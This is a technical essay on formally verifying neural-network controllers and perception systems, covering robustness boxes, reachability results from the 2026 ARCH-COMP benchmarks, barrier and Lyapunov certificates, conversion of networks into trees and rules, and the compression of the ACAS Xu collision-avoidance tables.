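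Researchers usually replace this set with small boxes around pictures they already have. This property, called local robustness, requires the network's answer to stay the same when every colour value moves by a small amount. It is precise and a verifier can check it, but it has little to do with how pictures vary in practice. If the camera turns by the width of one pixel, the values along the edge of a white line on dark asphalt may jump by 150 steps or more, which a guarantee for two or eight steps does not cover.

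The MetaRoom benchmark shows how hard it is to do better with boxes. Its networks recognise objects in indoor scenes, and its properties concern real camera movement. Each box comes from a detailed three-dimensional scan of the room, which was used to calculate the lowest and highest value of every pixel as the camera moved. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 cases and proved the property in 93. But the movements are minute, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

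The movements have to be small because a box describes a camera's motion poorly. As the camera slides along a line, the picture changes along a single curve. The box around that curve has 5,376 dimensions, one for each colour value, and contains every combination of the extremes. The proof has to cover all of these combinations, although the camera could produce almost none of them. With boxes spanning a fiftieth of a millimetre each, a verifier would need 500 proofs to cover one centimetre of travel in one direction, for one object in one room.

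### A generator in front of the controller

One way around the problem is to describe the pictures with another neural network. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark based on an aircraft taxiing controller that Sydney Katz and co-workers introduced in 2021. Its designers put a generator, a network that produces artificial camera pictures, in front of the controller and treated the two as one network.

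Engineers train such a generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish artificial pictures from real ones. The taxiing generator produces a picture from four numbers. Two describe the aircraft's state: its distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the taxiway. The other two, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent changes in the surroundings. The controller then turns the picture into a steering command.

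The picture is now an intermediate result, and the combined network has four inputs instead of thousands. An engineer can state a property in physical terms, such as the range of steering commands allowed at any position within a metre of the centre line. Each of the benchmark's properties requires the command to stay within a fixed margin of a simple linear formula throughout a small region of positions and angles. Nine tools solved all 60 cases, with 59 proofs and one counterexample, so current verifiers can comfortably handle the combined network.

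The proof assumes that the generator can produce a close enough match for every picture the real camera might take. Two numbers have to represent all the variation in light, weather and surface. Anything missing from the training pictures, such as snow or a parked vehicle, will probably be missing from the generator's output, in which case the proof does not cover it. The proof also excludes pictures that the generator makes only from values beyond the 0.8 limit.

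The proof also assumes that the generator draws the state it is given. If the input specifies a position two metres left of centre and the picture shows three, the proof links the steering command to the wrong position. Another benchmark tests for this kind of error. Its generators draw a road with a vehicle at a requested distance, the discriminator estimates the distance from the picture, and the property to be proved is that the estimate stays close to the request. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. The discriminator is also a trained network, so a counterexample could be due to an error in either the generator or the discriminator, but a generator that fails this check is a weak basis for a safety proof.

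Engineers can test a generator by comparing its pictures with real ones, though this gives statistical evidence with the same limits as track testing. The generator is in effect a model of the camera and the scene, and the proof depends on it just as it depends on the equations of motion. But physicists understand a braking car far better than anyone understands which pictures a trained generator leaves out.

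### Hand-written vision code

Replacing the network with hand-written code does not remove the gap. A program might find the centre line by searching each row of the picture for a run of at least five pixels brighter than 200 and returning the middle of that run. An engineer could prove that the program never crashes and that it returns the correct midpoint whenever a row contains exactly one such run. Neither proof would show that the run is the centre line, since a strip of sunlit water could also produce one and worn paint might not.

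The hand-written program can be just as brittle. It stops detecting a marking when the marking's brightness falls from 201 to 200, and a verifier would immediately report this as a failure of local robustness.

The advantage of the hand-written program is that an engineer can read its condition, "one bright run of at least five pixels", and measure how often it holds at an airport, at night and in rain. A network with millions of weights has no comparable readable condition, and the generator is an attempt to supply one from outside the network. The hand-written program is therefore easier to question, although both lack a definition of a centre line.

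Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the scene. If a warehouse prints square black-and-white codes on its floor, the designers decide what a valid code looks like and can write down the definition. They still have to allow for dirt, blur and shadows, but the set of possible images is much smaller, which helps both hand-written and trained code-reading software.

### The large models that drive robots

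Some robots now run on models that take camera pictures and a written instruction and produce movements. OpenVLA, an open model of this kind from 2024, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many as VGG16 and 100,000 times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, but the other factors also suggest that OpenVLA would be harder. It is a transformer with dozens of layers, compared with two or three in the competition's transformers. It takes whole pictures as input and produces each movement as a series of outputs, feeding the earlier ones back in to compute the next.

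The best undisputed result for small transformers in 2026 was a proof covering 123 of 200 images, each 32 by 32 pixels, with each colour value changing by at most one step in 255. No result in the competition approaches a proof about a robot model's behaviour across a room. A faster verifier would still require a specification, and "put the cup on the shelf without hurting anyone" is harder to write as a formula than "the taxiway is clear".

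A more realistic target is a small network that works on a large model's output. The text classifiers that make up a third of the competition's cases work this way. A language model converts each sentence into numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters reads 30 numbers and sorts the sentence into one of two classes, such as whether or not the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the network must give the same answer throughout a box of inputs that contains many rewordings of it. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662. Some of those counterexamples may match no real sentence, just as most points in a MetaRoom box match no real picture. The proofs also start from the 30 numbers, so they don't cover mistakes the language model makes in producing them. A robot's designers could verify a small final controller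 in the same way, but the large model that feeds it would remain unverified.

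## Proving safety of the network and the machine together

A proof about a single decision by the network doesn't cover how the machine behaves afterwards. In one benchmark from a 2026 competition, a small network reads a pendulum's angle and speed and sets a motor's torque. The angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from half a second after the start until one second. If the network updates the torque every 0.05 seconds, the pendulum meets this requirement from every permitted starting state. If it updates continuously, the angle is still above 1 radian after half a second in a run from one corner of the starting range. The network computes the same torque from the same reading in both cases, so no open-loop property, meaning a property of the network alone, can distinguish them.

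Engineers mostly use reachability analysis to prove a closed-loop property over a fixed period. They compute a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach in that time, and check that it includes no unsafe states.

### Following a set of states through the loop

The calculation starts from a set of states, such as a box of positions and speeds. The verifier bounds the network's outputs over this set, often with the same linear relaxations that work for single decisions. It then applies the equations of motion to all these states and commands, up to the moment of the next decision. It has to enclose the whole path as well as the end point, because a vehicle could hit an obstacle between two decisions. The set of states at the end point is the starting set for the next round.

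Reachability is undecidable for most hybrid automata, so tools generally compute enclosures of the reachable states up to a time limit. If no enclosure touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for that period. If one does, the system may be unsafe, or the bounds may just be too loose.

Suppose a warehouse truck follows a line on the floor, with shelves 2 metres away on either side. It starts within 1 metre of the line, and at each step the controller moves it halfway back to the line. A verifier that tracks the ranges of position and correction separately puts the position between −1 and 1 metres and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding them gives a new position between −1.5 and 1.5. One step later the bound is 2.25 metres, so the computed range overlaps the shelves, although the truck never gets more than 1 metre from the line. This happens because the separate ranges don't record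 that the correction always points back towards the line.

Better tools keep this relation. If x is the position and the network's correction is always within 0.1 metres of −0.5x, the next position is 0.5x plus an error of at most 0.1 metres. The bound on the truck's distance from the line then falls from 1 metre to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 in successive steps, and approaches 0.2. Each step adds a new error, but the truck's return to the line shrinks the earlier ones. If the system's motion instead increased the distance between neighbouring states by 20 percent per step, the same errors could add up to almost 19 metres after 20 steps.

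The machine's motion alone can loosen the bounds. When an oscillating machine's position and speed are plotted against each other, its state moves in loops. Suppose each step turns a square set of states by 45 degrees, and the verifier can store only upright boxes. The smallest upright box around the turned square has sides about 1.41 times as long, and the verifier must use this larger box as the start of the next step. After eight steps the real square is back where it began, but the verifier's box has sides 16 times as long.

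Verifiers limit this growth by using more flexible shapes, including some with curved edges. They can also split the starting set into pieces and follow each one separately, but splitting each of six ranges into ten parts gives a million pieces.

### The 2026 competition

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks in which a network controls a simulated machine. The networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The organisers ran every tool on the same hardware, and the verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025.

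The table covers 11 of the 12 benchmarks. On the twelfth, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, three tools proved safety for some initial climb rates and found violations for others. "Smaller start" means the tool succeeded only after its developers shrank the set of starting states, and a dash means no reported result.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
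|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.1 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Cart on a spring (three controllers) | 4 | Proved, 2–9 s | Proved, 3–7 s | Two proved, 0.04 s each | Proved, 0.1–66 s |
| Car driving to a target | 4 | Proved, 8 s | Proved, 11 s | – | Proved, 7 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Proved, 4 s | Proved, 0.6 s | Violation, 0.03 s | Proved, 4 s |
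| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | Undecided, 6 s | Proved, 67 s | – | Proved, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 4 | Violation, 6 s | Violation, 1 s | – | Violation, 0.4 s |
| Airplane | 12 | Violation, 7 s | Violation, 6 s | – | Violation, 2 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | Proved, 5 s | Proved, 3 s | Unclear, 0.9 s | Proved, 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | – | Smaller start, 10 s |
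| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Undecided, 95 s | – | – | Smaller start, 7 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | – | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Smaller start, 227 s | Undecided, 6 s | – | – |

Immrax models the network as updating continuously, which is why its result on the single pendulum differs. On attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list a violation for immrax in their table but describe a proof in their text.

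The quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, has to climb to a height of about 1 metre and be within 6 centimetres of it after five seconds. Its starting position and velocity are uncertain in all three directions. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the drone meets this requirement from every start in the given set. CROWN-Reach cut the set into 1,024 pieces and took nearly an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of each of the six starting variables was a hundred times narrower. It would take a trillion boxes of that size to fill the original set.

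Proving a violation is usually quicker than proving safety, because one bad run is enough. CORA first simulates random runs, and if one breaks the requirement, it recalculates that run with rigorous bounds. For the airplane, JuliaReach started from the highest permitted value of every variable, and the aircraft drifted too far sideways within seven decisions.

The pole on a cart has only four state variables, but its controller decides every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. Each of these 500 rounds can loosen the bounds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most of the tools failed because of this high frequency.

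### Two navigation controllers of the same size

In the navigation benchmark, a robot must avoid an obstacle and be inside a goal region after six seconds. The organisers supplied two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. They trained one by standard reinforcement learning on individual states. For the other, they adjusted the weights using whole sets of states, much as certified training does with pictures.

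CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller, about 180 times as long as the 2.3 seconds it took for the robustly trained one. CROWN-Reach took six times as long for the standard controller and split the starting set into 640 pieces instead of 25. JuliaReach could verify only the robustly trained controller. The robot, obstacle, goal and starting set were identical, so the difference comes from the networks' weights. The standard network's commands probably change more sharply between neighbouring states, which makes them harder to bound.

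Both controllers are frozen networks, and neither of the EU laws gives any reason to classify them differently. A legal line based on ease of verification would have to separate them. An assessor drawing that line would have to know how the manufacturer trained each network, or run a verifier.

However, a controller that is easier to verify does not necessarily behave better. Two tools proved that the standard navigation controller is also safe. The "more robust" double-pendulum controller violated its requirement, although that requirement set tighter limits than the one for the "less robust" controller.

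### Certificates that cover all time

A reachability proof that covers six seconds guarantees nothing after that. A certificate, which is a function of the system's state, can prove safety or stability for all time. The proof needs only one check that the function meets a few conditions throughout a region.

For the warehouse truck, the distance from the line is such a function. It is at most 1 metre at the start and at least 2 metres at the shelves. If it is at most 1 metre at one step, it is at most 0.6 metres at the next, so it never exceeds 1 metre, however long the truck runs. The function is a barrier certificate, and it works like the invariants in proofs about loops. The proof examines only one step, so bounds do not loosen from step to step.

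Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, give the general conditions on the function B. It must be at most some γ on every starting state and at least some η on every unsafe state. There must also be a threshold δ, with γ ≤ δ < η, such that no step takes the system from a state with B ≤ δ to one with B > δ. By a standard theorem, a system is safe if and only if such a function exists. But the theorem gives no way to find one, and a failed search does not show that the system is unsafe.

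A Lyapunov function proves stability, meaning that the machine settles at a target state from any starting point in a region it cannot leave. The function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else in the region, and always decreasing as the machine moves, like the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction.

Engineers often train a second network to serve as the certificate for a network controller. A verifier can combine the controller, the plant equations and the certificate into one formula and check it over a box of states, much as it checks an open-loop property. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained the controller and its Lyapunov function together. They searched for states where the function failed to fall and retrained on those states. They then verified the result with an extended version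 of α,β-CROWN, which was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, the general-purpose solver used in earlier work. Their proof leaves out a small zone around the target, where the trained function is not exactly zero.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) merges training and verification. Training minimises a measure, calculated over whole sets of states, of how far the certificate is from meeting its conditions. A value of zero proves the certificate valid.

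Proofs of this kind for neural controllers often concern systems with few state variables. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions for a network that levitates an iron ball. That system has three state variables. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

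Alavi and colleagues found barrier certificates for far larger systems: a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a road network with 1,000. Their method needs a monotone system, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers a later state. In a monotone traffic model, for example, adding cars to one road now never leads to fewer cars anywhere later. If the unsafe states are those with too many cars, the method needs to check only the most crowded corner of each box of states. The number of simulator runs can then grow in proportion to the number of variables, rather than exponentially as it would with a dense grid.

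The trained network in that method is the certificate rather than the controller, so the result with 13,659 variables does not show that neural controllers can be verified at that scale. The researchers also assume that the system is monotone, usually on physical grounds, and note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. Immrax uses a related embedding, which is fast but, like other reachable-set methods, produces an over-approximation.

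### Separating the plant from the network

Keeping the plant and replacing the controller can show how much of the difficulty comes from the network. The competition's 2020 edition, reported by Geretti and co-workers, included a drone that closely matches the quadrotor. It has the same equations, masses and starting ranges, but its controller is hand-written and consists of three short linear formulas. One sets the thrust from the height error and the vertical speed, and the other two correct roll and pitch.

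In 2020, all six tools verified the hand-written version, and the organisers considered dropping it as too easy. JuliaReach took 1.9 seconds, CORA 5.4 and the slowest tool 862. Six years later, CORA needed 33 seconds for the network version, and JuliaReach could not verify it for the full starting set. The hand-written controller also had a narrower target, within 2 centimetres of the required height. The comparison is inexact because the hand-written controller acted continuously and the computers were different, but most of the added difficulty evidently came from the network.

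The reason the tools failed on spacecraft docking is less clear. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to the requirement, a speed limit that rises with distance from the target. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the requirement doesn't affect the set CORA computes, and that set grew out of control. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) covers a rendezvous that uses the same type of linear equations and switches between hand-designed linear controllers. CORA verified all nine safe variants over 300 minutes of flight, with computing times of 11 to 239 seconds. The docking network had to be safe for only 40 seconds of flight. However, the rendezvous starts from a known velocity of zero, while the docking task allows a range of starting velocities. JuliaReach could prove the docking task safe once its developers halved that range, so the starting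 set is also part of the problem.

Some plants are hard to verify even without a controller. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) includes a pair of linked oscillators with four changing quantities and one unknown constant. CORA took 571 seconds on it, far longer than on the quadrotor and its network, and another tool, Ariadne, could not finish in a reasonable time. JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds, so difficulty also depends on the tool. Size matters much less when the equations are linear. Althoff and colleagues report that CORA verified a model of heat flow with 125,000 variables in about 20 minutes.

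A hand-designed controller does not guarantee a quick proof either. In the same report as the oscillators, verifying a car that follows a planned path by linear feedback, with sensor errors and disturbances, took 32 to 573 seconds. Verifying the network-controlled car in the table took 7 to 11 seconds, but its task was simpler and had almost no disturbance.

The verifier does not have to approximate a linear controller, so the error of 0.1 metres in the truck example would be zero. Althoff and colleagues include an electromechanical brake whose linear controller updates about a thousand times in a tenth of a second, twice as many decisions as the pole on the cart requires. JuliaReach verified the brake in 0.1 seconds. But many hand-written controllers are not linear. If a rule set contains a branch such as "if the gap is below 20 metres", the verifier must split any set of states that lies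 on both sides of that limit, and a long list of such rules can produce as many pieces as a network does.

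## Converting controllers between rules, tables and networks

Long rule lists and ReLU networks are hard to verify for a similar reason. Both divide the possible inputs into regions and apply a simple formula in each. Engineers can often store the same function in either form.

Take the warehouse truck that moves halfway back to its line at each step, and suppose that its steering can shift it by at most 0.4 metres per step. If x is the truck's position, an engineer can write the correction as a rule: −0.5x, limited to the range from −0.4 to 0.4. The same correction is

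0.4 − ReLU(0.5x + 0.4) + ReLU(0.5x − 0.4)

which is a network with two units. At half a metre from the line both versions give −0.25, and at 1 metre both give −0.4. An engineer can work out these weights with a pencil, or can train a two-unit network on examples of the rule until it computes the same function. The AI Act would exclude the written rule and probably cover the trained network, although the truck would move identically under either.

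### From a predictive controller to a network

Engineers can sometimes replace a model predictive controller's search with explicit formulas. If the plant model and the limits are linear and the controller minimizes a sum of squares, the possible states divide into flat-sided regions, and a linear formula gives the best command in each region. *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning* (Karg and Lucia, 2018) proves that ReLU networks can represent this control law exactly.

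The construction uses the fact that any continuous piecewise linear function is the difference between two convex ones, which only bend upwards. Each command therefore needs two networks, one for each convex function. A convex piecewise linear function is the largest of several linear formulas. ReLU units can find the larger of two numbers, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), and a deep network can repeat this comparison for each formula in turn. Each layer has one more unit than the machine has state variables, and each network has as many layers as its convex function has linear pieces.

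In a small example with two state variables, the control law has five regions and splits into two convex functions of three pieces each, so two networks with three layers of three units are enough to represent it exactly. Karg and Lucia trained the networks on 1,000 sample points rather than calculating the weights, and treated the result as exact once the largest error was below 0.001. A strict proof would have to allow for that error or use calculated weights.

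The number of regions usually grows with the horizon (the number of steps the controller plans ahead). For two masses joined by springs, a seven-step horizon gave 2,317 regions, which took up 692 kilobytes. Karg and Lucia also trained a much smaller network, with six layers of six units, to approximate this law in under 2 kilobytes. It took only 1.5 percent longer on average to bring the masses to rest, but its guarantee is statistical. They identified a set containing about 70 percent of the starting states that the exact controller handles safely. From that set, the network respects all limits with at least 98.5 percent probability, at a confidence level above 99.9 percent.

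### From a network to a tree

A decision tree runs an input through a series of yes-or-no tests and ends at a leaf, which holds an action or a formula. The 2023 paper *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* proves that every ReLU network without loops has an exactly equivalent tree with a linear formula at each leaf. Each test checks whether a particular unit is active, given the results of the earlier tests. The tests therefore involve weighted sums of all the inputs, which makes them harder to read than a test like "is the gap below 20 metres?"

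*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that converts networks that choose the highest-scoring action into decision trees. Like a branch-and-bound verifier, the program splits on undecided units, but it continues until every unit's state is settled. It then splits on which action scores highest. Linear programming removes branches that no input can reach. In the paper's smallest example, the network has a single ReLU unit and gives three actions the scores 0.001, 0 and ReLU(x). The tree tests whether x is above 0 and then whether it is above 0.001. The network takes the third action if x is above 0.001 and the first otherwise.

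If the number of inputs and layers is fixed, the tree's size grows only polynomially with the width of the layers, but the exponent is roughly the number of inputs times the number of layers. For one ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six layers of 50 units, the formula given by Chang and colleagues allows up to about 10⁴⁰ nodes, though the actual tree may be far smaller. But Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, show that M units can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, so 30 units can be enough for a billion leaves. The network is compact because many branches share the same units, whereas the tree lists every branch separately.

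Exact conversion is practical for small controllers. Chang and colleagues tested it on two standard simulated tasks, MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, and CartPole, in which a moving cart must balance a pole. They converted every controller in under a minute. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network for MountainCar and up to twice as fast for CartPole. They used their own general-purpose solver, so the gain might have been smaller with a specialised network verifier. Some of the gain probably comes from splitting the network into cases once, in advance, instead of repeating the split for each of the car's 200 decisions.

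Rules can also be converted into networks. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) proves that a three-layer network can encode any decision tree, with one unit in the first layer for each test. *Editable XAI* (2026) uses a similar exact conversion for hand-written trees. A hand-written list of rules can therefore become a neural network without any training.

### Distilling a network into a small tree

If the exact tree would be too large, engineers can train a small tree to imitate the network, which is called distillation. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an influential method called VIPER. The network first controls the machine while a program records each situation and the action taken and fits a tree to these records. The tree then takes over and may reach situations the network never would. The program records what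 the network would do in each situation the tree reaches and fits a new tree to all the records, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

The weighting makes the trees much smaller. For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point, while an older method without the weighting needed 7,967. For a simplified version of Pong, where the player only has to keep the ball in play, a tree with 31 nodes got a perfect score in 50 trial games. But a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wobbled and missed the ball. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding one test at the top of the tree, then proved in under five seconds that the corrected tree never loses.

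They also proved that a tree with a single test keeps the pole up in CartPole, but only for the first ten steps and with simplified equations of motion. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) examined longer runs using six trees with nearly perfect scores, three distilled by VIPER's method and three trained directly by trial and error. All six were provably safe for ten steps, but none could be proved safe for 200. Two of the distilled trees failed within 200 steps. One failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed the failure.

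König and colleagues then retrained trees on the counterexamples that their verifier found. On a version of MountainCar, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every permitted start. On CartPole, retraining raised the average number of provably safe steps from 64 to at least 93, but most runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory. As with hand-written rules, each of the tree's thresholds can split a set of states, and the pieces multiply over many steps despite the tree's simple form.

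### Rounding inputs to a grid

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, add a step that rounds each input to the nearest point on a grid before it reaches the network. The network can then receive only finitely many inputs, so it behaves like a lookup table, and an engineer can check it by running it on every grid point, without analysing its weights.

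The check must allow for the rounding. Suppose the program rounds the gap to the nearest 4 metres, so every gap between 26 and 30 metres becomes 28. A car travelling at 20 metres per second has to brake at 27 metres, so the network must brake when it receives 28. It will also brake at 29.9 metres, slightly earlier than necessary. A finer grid reduces this effect but has more cells.

Jia and Rinard tried the method on networks trained for aircraft collision avoidance, using a grid of 860,672 cells. Running their larger network on every cell took 0.87 seconds on one processor core, and the results can be used to check any number of open-loop properties. ReluVal, a conventional verifier, took 171 seconds to check a single property of the same network. The method works for any type of layer, including tanh units, for which exact verification may be undecidable. If the engineer runs the network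 on the deployed hardware and software, the results also include the real rounding errors. The same method can check hand-written programs with few inputs.

This method scales poorly with the number of inputs. The table below assumes 40 values per input and a speed of a million cells per second, roughly what Jia and Rinard achieved.

| Inputs | Cells | Time to run them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 0.002 seconds |
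| 5 | 102 million | Under 2 minutes |
| 7 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | About 2 days |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | About 330 years |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10³² | About 3.5 × 10¹⁸ years |

Even a computer a million times faster would need trillions of years to check every combination of 20 inputs. Exhaustive checking therefore works well for a brake controller that takes only speed and distance as inputs, but is infeasible for one that takes a camera image.

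Rounding inside the network, by contrast, makes verification harder. Manufacturers often store weights and intermediate results at low precision to save memory and power. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that this can make verification PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, extend input rounding to closed-loop properties. They divide the possible collisions into small sets of states and work backwards one decision at a time, running the network on rounded states to see which earlier states could have led there. They caution that a proof for the rounded system does not show that the original is safe, so the manufacturer has to keep the rounding step in the product.

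### The argument from conversion

These conversions are an argument against the idea that a controller's origin determines whether anyone can verify it. Two controllers that compute the same function send the same commands in every state, so any requirement on those commands, or on the machine's resulting motion, holds for both or for neither. Engineers can therefore prove a requirement for one controller by proving it for the other and proving that the two are equivalent. Chang and colleagues propose using their trees this way, with engineers verifying the tree and running the network, which could not work if training in itself made a controller unverifiable.

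In practice the two versions must also match in rounding and response time, but engineers can check both.

A defender of the legal line could accept all this and reply that hand-written and trained controllers still tend to differ in size and structure. People usually write braking rules with a few measurements and a few cases, but often use training for tasks with many inputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that the trade-off between speed and precision is especially sharp for policies with many inputs. An exact conversion that produces 10⁴⁰ nodes is too large to be useful.

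This reply is right about typical cases, but it means that whether a controller was learned is only a rough guide to how hard it is to verify. The predictive controller for the two masses involved no training, yet its control law has 2,317 regions. Karg and Lucia tried to arrange such laws into search trees and found the computation intractable for horizons of three steps or more. The 31-node Pong tree came entirely from training, and a solver could verify it in seconds.

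The argument also fails for approximate conversions, because a distilled tree is a new controller. Bastani and colleagues report that the original network did not miss the ball that the tree missed in simplified Pong, but they could not tell whether the network made other mistakes. Their later proof covers only the corrected tree, so the network's safety remains unknown. A distilled tree can also move the machine differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), the network holds a pole upright, while the tree switches between fixed forces and keeps the pole rocking within a narrow range.

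Even close agreement between a network and the tree distilled from it may guarantee very little. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled networks that steer a group of simulated drones into trees of about 1,800 tests each. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9 percent of the time. Using a probabilistic model of the trees, they calculated a 0.3 percent chance of a collision during a 200-step flight, below their limit of 1 percent.

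To apply this result to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal had to assume that any disagreement between the tree and the network could cause a collision. With a 2.1 percent chance of disagreement at each of 200 steps, the bound on the collision probability is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. This method could guarantee the 1 percent limit only if the tree and the network disagreed on no more than about one decision in 29,000, but they disagreed on about one in 48. Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks directly and found a collision rate of 0.2 percent, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the networks meet the limit.

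## One collision-avoidance policy as a table, a network and a decision diagram

One group of engineers trained neural networks to approximate the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Another group later stored the tables' decisions exactly in binary decision diagrams, which are compressed chains of yes-or-no tests. Comparing the two comes close to a controlled experiment on whether a controller's form affects what engineers can prove about it. The main flaw is that the groups started from different versions of the tables.

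### How an optimiser fills the tables

The tables come from a Markov decision process, a model in which the chance of each next situation depends only on the present situation and the action taken. A situation in ACAS Xu has seven parts: the distance, direction and relative heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system can advise a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right, or report "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

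The score for each advisory is its average total penalty, and the table gives the advisory with the lowest score. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near collision and 5 for a turn. If flying on carries a 2 percent risk of a near collision and turning carries a 0.1 percent risk, the scores are 20 and 6, so the advisory is to turn. If flying on carries only a 0.3 percent risk and turning removes it, the scores are 3 and 5, so the advisory is to fly on despite the small risk.

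Boniol and colleagues worked with the certified version, which has a separate table for each of the five previous advisories. Each table covers 10 values for the time to loss of vertical separation, 12 for each aircraft's speed, 41 for distance and 39 for each of the two angles. Each table therefore has nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 megabytes, and the five together take up about 4.7 gigabytes.

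### Why 45 networks replaced a table

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) starts from an earlier prototype with 120 million grid points. The optimiser's output table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning the grid reduced this to just over 2 gigabytes, but older certified aircraft computers could hold only about 120 megabytes. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6 percent of states, compared with 2 percent for a 2.4-megabyte network.

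The training had to preserve the order of the scores as well as their values. If the two best advisories score 6.0 and 6.2, an error of 0.3 can reverse the decision, while an error of 3 does not change it if they score 6 and 20. The researchers therefore gave extra weight to errors that could change the order. This raised the share of the table's turn advisories that the network kept from 72 to 74 percent with ordinary training to 90 to 94 percent.

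This network was 50 times slower than looking up the table, which matters because the system may have to handle 30 intruders every second. Julian and colleagues therefore split the data by previous advisory and by nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation, and trained a small network for each of the 45 combinations. Only one network runs at a time, so this approach is about as fast as the table.

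They then simulated 10 million encounters with sensor noise. The chance of a near collision was 1.47 in 10,000 with the table and 1.45 in 10,000 with the final networks. The difference is too small to favour either, which suggests that the networks were about as safe as the table on average. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often, in 3.1 percent of encounters compared with 2.7 percent for the table.

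### How a decision diagram stores a table

Suppose an aircraft should turn if an intruder is close and is also either ahead or converging. A decision tree that checks "ahead?", "converging?" and "close?" in that order on every branch needs seven tests. A binary decision diagram needs only three because it merges identical branches. If the intruder is ahead, the diagram goes straight to "close?". If not, it goes to "converging?", and a yes there leads to the same "close?" test.

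The diagram's size depends on the order of its tests. If "close?" comes before "converging?", the diagram needs four tests, because "close?" determines the action for an intruder ahead but leads to another test for one that is not.

For ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues numbered the grid values in each dimension and wrote the numbers in binary, which gives 30 bits per state. They chose a code in which consecutive numbers differ in only one bit, because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory. In ordinary binary, going from 7 to 8 changes four bits (0111 to 1000), which would hide the similarity. For one table, a program that changed the order in which bits are tested cut the diagram from about 902,000 tests to 484,000.

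The finished diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes per table, and the researchers checked the resulting code against every table entry. Leaving out the scores and listing only the decisions, at three bits each, would shrink each table by a factor of 28, to about 34 megabytes. The diagram reduces the size by a further factor of 12 to 19.

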